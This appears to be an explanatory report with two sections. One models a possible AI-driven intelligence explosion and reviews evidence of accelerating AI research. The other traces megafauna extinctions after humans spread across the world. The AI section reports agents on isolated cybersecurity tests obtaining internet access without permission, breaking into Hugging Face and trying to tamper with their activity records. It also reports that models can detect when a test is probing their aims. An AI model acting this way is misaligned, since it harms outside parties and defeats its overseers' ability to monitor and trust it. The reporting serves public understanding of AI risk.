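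To turn the estimates into a timetable, Chan and colleagues average the central values, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software quality doubles, twice the labour makes research 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as productive, while the greater difficulty cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^1.01, or about 2.0. Growth is then 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how often better software now halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

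The result is sensitive to r. The table shows the result for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months |

Even without their intervals, the central estimates give answers ranging from nine months to two and a half years. The equation must also fail at some point, because if every doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computers have physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

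The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and that date is uncertain. In a February 2026 forecast included in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates Anthropic's figures for AI-led work and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The 17-month calculation may also underestimate early progress, because it uses today's rate for the first doubling, and going from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions could speed up research at once.

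### What could slow the loop

In computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, because people make the easy discoveries first. In AI research, the workforce could grow much faster. If AI research were fully automated, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of automated researchers by a hundred within months or years, according to Chan and colleagues. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

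The estimates of r already allow for diminishing returns, but they may do so poorly. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of error to make r look too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train it with a lot of computing power.

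Other errors could make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. The equation also treats a more capable AI as equivalent to several less capable ones, but one brilliant researcher may have ideas that no number of mediocre ones would. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested equations of this type only against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to a field that doubles every few weeks means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

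Computing power is the most disputed friction. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of AI researchers would have to share the same machines. In economic terms, the question is whether labour can replace equipment or the two are complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two versions of the analysis gave opposite results. In the basic version, labour could replace computing power fairly easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing machines. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour was a poor substitute, and extra researchers would mostly wait for machines.

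We can't tell which version is right from four companies over eleven years. The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments predict what will happen in a very large model. Sometimes they do, and developers already rely on such extrapolations, but some techniques that help a small model do little for a large one. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion, so an experiment that has to be 1% of the size of the largest run still uses 1% of that run's computing power.

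A shortage of data is a smaller obstacle in AI research than in other fields. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A change to a training program can also often be checked by running it, while checking an idea in biology may take months of experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that was superhuman at software long before it was superhuman at medicine, which Chan and colleagues note would give society more time to respond.

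Some research tasks may resist automation, and these would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), which covers hardware as well as software, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that explosive growth remains possible in principle if automation advances quickly enough, since the share of work left to people keeps shrinking. This is a mathematical result, and nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

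Training runs, which can take three months or more, are a further source of delay. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling from the third onwards is shorter than that. To keep to that schedule, either most of the improvement would have to come from changing existing models without a new run, or training would have to become much quicker. Both are happening to some extent, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far they can go. They point to Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how the time between rounds of research affects an explosion. If every round had to wait three months for a new model, later rounds could still bring larger gains than earlier ones, but 17 months would probably be too short an estimate.

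### Has the loop started?

AI could speed up research a good deal without setting off an explosion. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses a stricter standard called self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems meet it when they can accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power for training. When the paper appeared in July, productivity gains from AI had not reached that level, although Chan and colleagues read the paper as showing that newer systems were probably getting close.

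METR's November review of Anthropic makes the gap look smaller. According to the findings Zvi quotes, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

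METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop the loop, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the first evidence on the question from an outside reviewer with access to a leading laboratory, but it is weak. METR was not confident in the conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review as more detailed information arrived. Zvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

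Some of the apparent acceleration may not be real. The benchmark index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI research can also accelerate for ordinary reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that technique, and a single invention can raise the pace once without starting a self-improvement loop.

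So the review does not overturn the finding of Cunningham and colleagues. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but it did not show that progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that they described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make major contributions on its own. The review still counts against the view that an AI-driven acceleration is remote. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

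### A century of progress in a decade

Faster AI research would also give people less warning of other dangers, because the resulting AI could speed up research in many fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by asking readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. In this version of history, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

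If everything sped up equally, as Forethought points out, the same events would simply happen faster. The problem is that people would still think, learn and persuade one another at the usual rate, and parliaments and regulators would still work to their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second picture, in which the century lasts a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In either picture, a danger that would once have given people ten years' notice gives them the equivalent of one year.

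The thought experiment shows how bad an accelerated decade would be for human decisions, and Forethought uses growth rates to argue that one is coming. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power in the largest training runs, need about a third as much for the same result, and gain roughly another factor of three from improvements after training. Once the work of AI systems rivals that of all human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

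More research effort does not bring a proportional amount of new technology. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics to speed up less. A century of progress in a decade would require the slower fields to accelerate too, or the faster ones to make up for them. But the warning about human decisions would still apply if progress sped up less than tenfold. A threefold acceleration would leave people two years to debate a new weapon instead of six.

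### The case that adoption will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people will have decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the later stages, in which companies build products, people adopt them and society reorganises around them. Invention can speed up while the later stages take as long as they always have. They point out that factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of total working hours.

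Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can't learn many important abilities without practice in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people expand a system's use cautiously. If they are right, slow adoption holds back AI's abilities as well as its effects. Systems that do well in their developers' own tests often do worse in real use. When outsiders checked a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

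People who expect ample warning also argue that ability alone doesn't give an AI power. It gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, and people rarely give an important job to a system that has not done well at a minor one. To get an important job, a system with bad aims would have to behave well through years of minor ones, observed by many different users. They therefore expect the warnings to come early and often and to do little harm, leaving people time to act on each one.

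Newer evidence supports parts of this. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard automatic test. Narayanan and Kapoor would also predict the gap between the gains that Anthropic's employees report and the company's actual acceleration, since an organisation has other steps that don't get faster. Their forecast has done worse in the AI industry itself, where AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in about 16 months. Programming at an AI company is unusually easy to automate because the work is digital, the results are quick to check and the employees understand the tool, but it is also the work that could drive an intelligence explosion.

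### Danger before adoption

Slow adoption of AI gives people time to prepare only if the danger comes from its widespread use. AI companies use their own systems first, and the public may not see a model until months after the company has started using it. The unreleased models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October, the Indian Express reports. Even if hospitals and factories took thirty years to adopt AI, that would not delay an intelligence explosion that needed only a laboratory's computers and its own AI.

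The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI can do harm before any customer adopts it. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. An AI can also do harm without leaving the laboratory. If it has bad aims and helps to build its successor, it might pass those aims on. The more research AI does, the fewer people have the knowledge or the opportunity to find out.

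Defenders of the slow-adoption view can answer that the break-in was a digital crime, that people discovered it within days, and that an AI would have less to seize in a society that had not handed its industry to machines. This is a good reason to think slow adoption makes people safer, but it doesn't show that they would have decades of warning. An AI that came out of an intelligence explosion in a laboratory could be far more capable than the agents at Hugging Face, and people would first encounter it at that level, without years of experience with weaker versions.

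People therefore need to know how far ahead the laboratories' internal systems are. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either cover internal use inadequately or don't specify which measurements companies must report.

### What would count as a warning?

If the model of the feedback loop is right, the first sign of an explosion would be a change in pace. Developers would see the doubling times of their software shrink and the share of research done by AI approach 100%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly what would mark the beginning, but a government that waited for proof that the pace had doubled could use up most of its warning time. In their 17-month calculation, the pace of progress takes about nine and a half months to double and only another seven and a half to reach ten times the original. METR's estimate for Anthropic, based on about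 a year of data, is still too imprecise to distinguish confidently between an acceleration of 1.5 and one of 2.8.

Anthropic has already had trouble recognising a threshold of this type. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Although Anthropic had chosen the threshold beforehand and had better data than anyone else, it was still unclear whether the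 acceleration had reached it.

METR had raised a related complaint in the spring, when it reviewed the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). A company that expects to go on developing AI has an interest in reading ambiguous evidence as reassuring. It may also have honest reasons for keeping the best evidence to itself. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's November report by saying that they protect commercial secrets and that details of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

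Bad behaviour is a different sort of sign, which officials and the public can understand without statistics. The Hugging Face incident was such a warning, however people interpreted it. Developers also look for these signs by putting models in staged situations where they could cheat or disobey, but this works only while the models can't recognise the staging. In a study that METR published on 16 November, Uzay Girit and colleagues compared 19 tests of models' aims with 36 tests of their abilities, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake. Failure on a test of aims is still useful evidence, but a model that passes may have good aims or may have noticed that it was being tested.

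## What happened to other species when humans spread?

Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, evolved in Africa and spread across almost all the habitable land on Earth. New Zealand was the last large area they settled, about 700 years ago. Most of the world's largest land animals died out during this expansion. Biologists call large animals megafauna, usually meaning those above 44 or 45 kilograms, though some set the limit at 10. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Eleven survive: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two kinds of wild cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe.

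### What disappeared, and when

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, searched the scientific literature for mammals of 10 kilograms or more that vanished from at least one continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They included 177 species. The table combines their counts with dates from Svenning and colleagues. The counts total more than 177 because a species that vanished from two continents is counted twice.

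| Region | Large mammal species lost | Main period of losses | Earlier kinds of human present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Spread over a longer time than elsewhere | Yes, humans evolved there |
| Asia | 38 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area | Yes, in most of it |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area | Yes, in most of it |
| Australia and New Guinea | 26 | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | No |
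| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 | No |
| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 | No |

Australia lost the largest share of its large animals. Nearly 90% of its land species above 44 kilograms had disappeared by about 46,000 years ago, according to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*. North America lost 37 or 38 genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals, between 70% and 80% of the total. Most island extinctions happened later because people reached the islands later. Large animals disappeared from the Antilles about 4,000 years ago, from Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and from New Zealand about 600 years ago.

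Few small animals, plants or sea creatures went extinct in the same period. So any explanation has to account for the size of the animals that died out as well as the different dates of the extinctions.

### Overkill or climate?

In the 1960s the American geoscientist Paul Martin proposed that hunters had caused the losses, an idea he called overkill. He thought the animals were naive prey, which did not recognise people as dangerous because their ancestors had never met any. Animals on some remote islands still behaved this way when Europeans first described them. In the Galápagos in 1835, for example, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

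In the "blitzkrieg" version of Martin's hypothesis, hunters wiped out large animals within a few centuries of arriving. A slower version, sometimes called "sitzkrieg", adds fires, broken-up habitat and disease to the hunting. Svenning and colleagues think people were the main cause but reject the blitzkrieg as a general account, because in many places people and large animals lived side by side for thousands of years. In South America, sites where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years.

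Other researchers attribute the extinctions to climate change. In the Americas, people spread at about the time the last ice age was ending, so the dates alone can't show which was responsible. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) present the arguments for climate in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. Archaeologists have found few North American sites where people killed megafauna. Bison lost much of their genetic diversity before people arrived, and several surviving species became smaller. A species of spruce also died out, which hunters could hardly have caused.

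Stewart and colleagues also ran a statistical test, using the number of radiocarbon-dated human sites and animal remains as rough measures of human and animal populations between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Their method allowed for the uncertainty in each date, which they say earlier work had confused with real changes in population. Animal numbers fell when temperatures fell, but the researchers found no relationship between animal and human numbers.

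That result counts against the simplest form of overkill, in which more hunters always means fewer animals. It doesn't exclude a slower form, because a steady number of hunters can gradually reduce a slow-breeding species, and then the two populations would not rise and fall together. Counts of dated sites are also a very indirect measure of hunting.

Svenning and colleagues answer the argument that climate caused the extinctions mostly by looking further back in time. Ice ages had come and gone many times in the past million years, some of them more severe than the last, without wiping out the largest animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years and in Europe for 18 million before they disappeared. Many of the lost species ate a wide variety of plants and lived in several climates. In eastern North America, spores of a fungus that grows on dung became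 scarce before the cold spell that some researchers blame, which suggests that the animals producing the dung were already in decline.

The global comparison by Sandom and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They divided the continents into 229 countries and smaller regions, calculated what proportion of its large mammals each had lost, and compared the losses with climate change and human history. They measured climate change as the change in temperature and rainfall since the coldest part of the last ice age. They classified human history by whether humans had evolved in the area, earlier kinds of human had arrived before *Homo sapiens*, or *Homo sapiens* had been the first to arrive. Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, while the best climate model accounted for 20%. California's climate changed relatively little, yet it lost 21 species, 53% of its large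 mammals. Larger temperature changes were associated with heavier losses only in the regions that earlier kinds of human had occupied, mainly in Europe and Asia.

Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate their past population sizes. They found that 91% of the species had declined, and that human expansion explained the timing better than climate did. If competition from the species that went extinct had been holding the survivors back, the survivors should have become more common after those extinctions.

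Australia remains the hardest case to explain. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues analysed 659 fossil ages in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016) and found that the losses did not track dryness or climatic instability. They estimated that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, which is hard to reconcile with rapid extermination by hunters. In *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* (2020), Hocknull, Lewis and colleagues described Queensland fossils only about 40,000 years old from at least 13 extinct species, including the largest known kangaroo. They linked the extinctions to worsening water supplies and changing vegetation, and noted that more than three-quarters of Australia and New Guinea has no reliably dated fossils from the critical period.

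There is almost no direct evidence of hunting in Australia, and researchers recently rejected the best-known example. Michael Archer had helped to publish that example, a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo from a cave in Western Australia. In *Australia's First Peoples*, Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025) scanned the bone and concluded that the cut was made after the bone had dried and cracked, probably after it had become a fossil. Whoever made the cut may have been collecting fossils.

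The evidence that people hunted megafauna in South America has grown stronger. Luciano Prates and colleagues found that megafauna made up more than 80% of the animal bones at 15 of 20 sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, according to Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened to South America’s Megafauna?* (2025). The sites date from 13,000 to 11,600 years ago. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, a study of bones bitten by sabre-toothed cats, is more cautious, noting that some sites in Argentina contain only one or two individuals of each species and that people may have gathered some of those bones for fuel.

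The worldwide pattern of extinctions is much easier to explain if human expansion played a part. The largest animals died out at different times in different places, each time after people arrived. It is still unclear how much climate contributed in particular regions, and in Australia the dating is too poor to support a confident answer.

### Why Africa kept more of its large animals

In Sandom and colleagues' data, no country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78%. The usual explanation is coevolution. African animals lived with human ancestors for millions of years as those ancestors slowly became better hunters, and the animals that kept their distance left more young. In Australia and the Americas, the first humans the animals met were already expert hunters.

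The contact in Africa was certainly long. Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)*, describe early humans cutting up elephants there long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Southern Asia also had a long human history and fairly light losses, which further supports the explanation.

African animals also fear people today. In *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, Liana Zanette and colleagues (2023) hid speakers and cameras at waterholes around Kruger National Park. They played recordings of people talking calmly, lions, hunting sounds and harmless birds to 19 species. Across more than 4,000 trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lion recordings. Elephants and rhinoceroses abandoned the waterhole faster when they heard people. Coevolution would predict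 this fear, although the animals could also have learned it from hunters in recent centuries.

Svenning and colleagues say the form of the ancient adaptation is unclear, but mention smaller bodies and faster breeding as changes seen in animals that people hunt now. There are several rival explanations. Tropical diseases that had evolved alongside humans may have kept human populations in Africa small. Or human ancestors may have wiped out the most vulnerable species long before the period in the table, leaving only tougher ones to count.

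The evidence for that earlier elimination is mixed. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that large meat-eaters died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew and as vegetation changed. The biggest plant-eaters have a different history. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026) modelled 396 species of African hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years, using 3,327 fossil finds. As the continent dried out, extinction became about three times as common for animals of all sizes. New small species formed fast enough to replace those lost, but new species of the largest animals did not.

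Hunting can't have started the decline of Africa's megaherbivores, which began more than four million years ago, before any human ancestor could have hunted them effectively. Cantalapiedra and colleagues find no sign that large size made extinction more likely in Africa during the last 130,000 years. Svenning and colleagues, who compare the proportions of species lost, find that large animals were hit harder even there. Africa lost so few species in that period that different methods can easily give different answers.

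The link between long contact with humans and lighter losses is therefore well established. Coevolution is a plausible explanation, but it is less certain than the link itself, because Africa is a single continent with its own climate, diseases and evolutionary history, and its dozens of countries are not independent tests.

### Two extinctions with dates

In New Zealand, large animals died out so soon after people arrived that there is little doubt people were the cause. Polynesians, the ancestors of the Māori, settled the islands as recently as AD 1280, according to *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis*, a study of Māori ancestral sayings about extinct animals. They found moa, flightless birds that could weigh more than 200 kilograms. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* dates the extinction of New Zealand's megafauna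 to the fifteenth century.

In *Rapid Extinction of the Moas* (2000), Richard Holdaway and Chris Jacomb tested whether such a fast extinction was possible, using a population model that tracks how many birds of each age survive and breed each year. They found that hunting and habitat destruction could have wiped out all 11 species then recognised in less than 100 years. The dates above suggest that the extinction took somewhat longer, perhaps 120 to 220 years.

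A very small human population was enough to wipe out New Zealand's moa. In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), Holdaway and colleagues estimated that the country had no more than about 2,000 inhabitants, or roughly one person for every 130 square kilometres, before the birds vanished from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. In *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014), Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied DNA from 281 moa of four species and found no decline during the 4,000 years before the extinction. Moa took up to a decade to mature, and their only serious predator before people came was a giant eagle.

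Steller's sea cow died out even faster. This relative of the dugong grew to about eight metres and fed on seaweed in shallow water. In 1741 the Russian ship *St. Peter* ran aground on what is now Bering Island, in the North Pacific. The ship's naturalist, Georg Steller, recorded the animal's anatomy and how to kill and eat it (Pyenson 2024, *How teeth, tusks and horny pads evolved together in sea cows*). Fur traders then stopped at the island for meat on their way to Alaska. By 1768, 27 years after Steller first saw it, the sea cow was extinct.

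Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley reconstructed the hunt from expedition records in *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (2006). They used the dugong's breeding rates because nobody had measured the sea cow's. They calculated that the traders killed the animals at more than seven times the rate the population could sustain. Much of the killing was wasteful. The traders also killed sea otters, which ate the urchins that fed on the same seaweed as the sea cows. Turvey and Risley thought it unlikely that any resulting loss of seaweed contributed to the extinction.

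The sea cows that Steller met were a remnant of a larger population. Their genome has about as little variation as that of the last woolly mammoths, which lived on Wrangel Island 4,000 years ago. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* concludes that the decline began before people reached the Bering Sea. Other biologists have disputed this, and Sharko, Rastorguev and colleagues (2022) answer them in *Reply to*. Hunters killed the last population, whatever caused the earlier decline.

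### Why most prey could not change in time

Hunters could improve their methods faster than their prey could evolve defences. A person who made a better spear point, or found that fire would drive animals towards a trap, could teach others the same season. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* links the extinctions of large animals in South America to the spread of one design of stone point and to human population growth. An inherited change in the prey, such as greater wariness, could spread only as wary animals had more surviving young than trusting ones. That takes many generations, and in the largest animals a generation can last decades.

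Large animals also replace their losses slowly. In the University of Alaska Fairbanks article *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, the archaeologist Ben Potter notes that the biggest plant-eaters have few young, at long intervals, and had no natural predators as adults. Breeding this slowly works well while adults rarely die, but it leaves a species vulnerable to a new predator that kills adults.

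Suppose a herd of 1,000 can grow by at most 5% a year, and hunters kill 8%. The herd shrinks by 3% a year, so after t years it has 1,000 × 0.97^t animals. It halves when 0.97^t = 0.5, which gives

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years.

If hunting shrinks a population of 1,000 animals by 3% a year, half are left after 23 years, about one generation for an elephant, and 48 are left after a century. The hunting doesn't have to be reckless, and hunters who saw 1,000 animals one year and 970 the next would probably not notice a difference. A species whose population could grow by 30% a year would easily make up for the same hunting.

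The example assumes that hunters take fewer animals as the herd shrinks. If they need 80 carcasses every year, the herd falls to zero in about 20 years, because each year's kill is a larger share of what remains. Rare animals are usually harder to catch, which slows the decline. But hunters who can live on other food, such as fish or smaller game, don't go hungry when the large animals become scarce, and they can keep killing the last ones whenever they meet them.

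A shrinking population can sometimes adapt before it disappears, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt worked out the conditions in *When Does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). In their model, a sudden change leaves a population badly suited to its surroundings, so deaths exceed births. Natural selection favours the individuals that cope best, and if their advantage is heritable, the average animal copes a little better in each generation. The population falls until births again match deaths, then recovers, unless it has become so small that chance events wipe it out.

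How far a population falls can depend heavily on how fast it adapts, as a made-up example shows. Imagine 10,000 animals whose numbers fall by 30% in the first generation. If adaptation reduces this loss by five percentage points per generation, the decline stops after six generations with about 3,050 animals left. If it reduces the loss by only two points, the decline lasts 15 generations and leaves about 675. A population that started with 500 animals would drop to about 150 in the first case and 34 in the second, few enough that a hard winter or a disease could kill the rest.

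Moa and sea cows had little chance of adapting to human hunting. They bred slowly, so few generations passed before they went extinct. The sea cows were already few and had little genetic variation for selection to work on. Hunting did not ease off to give either group time to adapt.

### Species that did adjust

Animals that learn from one another can adapt to a new threat without waiting for natural selection. *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers* (2021), by Hal Whitehead, Tim Smith and Luke Rendell, reports a case from the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whalers. In the North Pacific, the rate at which crews harpooned the sperm whales they sighted fell by about 58% within a few years of whaling reaching a region.

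Sperm whales live in family groups that often meet, and a model in which inexperienced families copied experienced ones fitted the decline in whalers' success rate. Whitehead and colleagues also found evidence against a drop in the whalers' skill, since the first crews in the North Pacific had been no more successful than others when they hunted elsewhere. Killing the most vulnerable whales first would not have lowered the rate so quickly. Nobody observed the copying, so social learning is an inference from the speed of the change.

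The whales' new defences worked against men in rowing and sailing boats. Twentieth-century whalers had engines and explosive harpoons. They killed more than 700,000 sperm whales, according to Robert Rocha and colleagues' *Emptying the Oceans* (2014). The species survived partly because it was numerous and widespread, and partly because most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s.

Moose can recover a fear that their recent ancestors lost. For *Recolonizing Carnivores and Naïve Prey* (2001), Joel Berger, Jon Swenson and Inga-Lill Persson studied places in North America and Scandinavia where wolves or brown bears were returning after an absence of 50 to 130 years. At first the moose were easy prey, and bears in Scandinavia killed unusually many adults. Around Yellowstone, mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to recorded wolf howls, so the fear returned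 in less than one generation.

This shows that prey can lose their naivety, but moose had advantages that moa lacked. The ancestors of moose had lived with wolves and bears for a very long time, and probably passed on the ability to learn quickly about such predators. A mother that loses a calf also survives and can behave differently the next year. When hunters kill the adult, only animals that watched or escaped can learn from the attack.

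Many mammals now avoid people by being more active at night. *The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (Gaynor et al., 2018) combined 76 studies of 62 species on six continents. Each study compared animals in areas or seasons with more and less human disturbance. On average, disturbance raised the share of activity at night by a factor of 1.36. An animal that had split its activity evenly between day and night would now do 68% of it at night. Animals responded this way to hikers as well as hunters, which shows a general wariness of people. The shift may harm them, since an animal adapted to daylight may find less food in the dark.

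The African elephants of Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique changed genetically. During the civil war of 1977 to 1992, armed groups killed elephants for ivory and meat, and the population fell by more than 90%. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton et al., 2021) compared old film and photographs with recent surveys and found that the proportion of females without tusks had risen from 18.5% to 50.9%. The paper's simulations indicated that such a large rise was very unlikely to be due to chance, and that tuskless females had been about five times as likely to survive as those with tusks.

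Selection could act this quickly because the variant was already common and killing was so intense. The researchers traced tusklessness to a region of the X chromosome. The variant appears to kill males before birth, so a tuskless mother can lose about half her sons. Tusklessness did not save the population by itself. Numbers kept falling during the war and recovered once the killing stopped and the park was protected again. Tusklessness helped mainly because poachers wanted ivory, and would have been little defence against hunters who wanted only meat.

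### What separated the survivors from the lost

In *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary 'megafauna' extinctions* (2002), Chris Johnson compared extinct and surviving mammals from Australia, Eurasia, the Americas and Madagascar, and found that slow breeders were at high risk of extinction whatever their size. Large animals suffered most because they usually breed slowly. The slow breeders that survived tended to live in dense vegetation, and many were active at night or lived in trees, so people met them less often.

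Distance could also protect a species as long as people stayed away. Mammoths lasted thousands of years longer on Wrangel Island than in most of their former range. Tasmanian devils still live in Tasmania but vanished from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced the dingo. The sea cow had a refuge around Bering Island until a shipwreck brought people there.

Some animals do better near people than away from them. Rats, house mice and pigeons eat crops and discarded food, shelter in buildings and breed faster than people can kill them. Coyotes have spread across most of North America despite long campaigns to shoot, trap and poison them. They eat almost anything, and a female can have a litter of about six pups before she is two years old.

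Other species survived because people found them useful. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, while its domesticated descendants number well over a billion. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that livestock outweigh all wild mammals by about 14 to 1. Measured by population, domestication has been extremely successful for cattle, but people control where they live, whether they breed and when they die.

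Deliberate protection has saved several large, slow-breeding species that could not have saved themselves. The last wild European bison died in 1927, and all those alive today descend from 12 captive animals. Since the early 1960s, Europe's bison and beaver populations have each grown by more than 16,000%, and its wolf population by more than 1,800%, according to figures that Svenning and colleagues cite. These percentages are high partly because few animals were left at the start. The species recovered because people changed the laws and became more tolerant of wild animals, so they did not have to outbreed or outwit their hunters.

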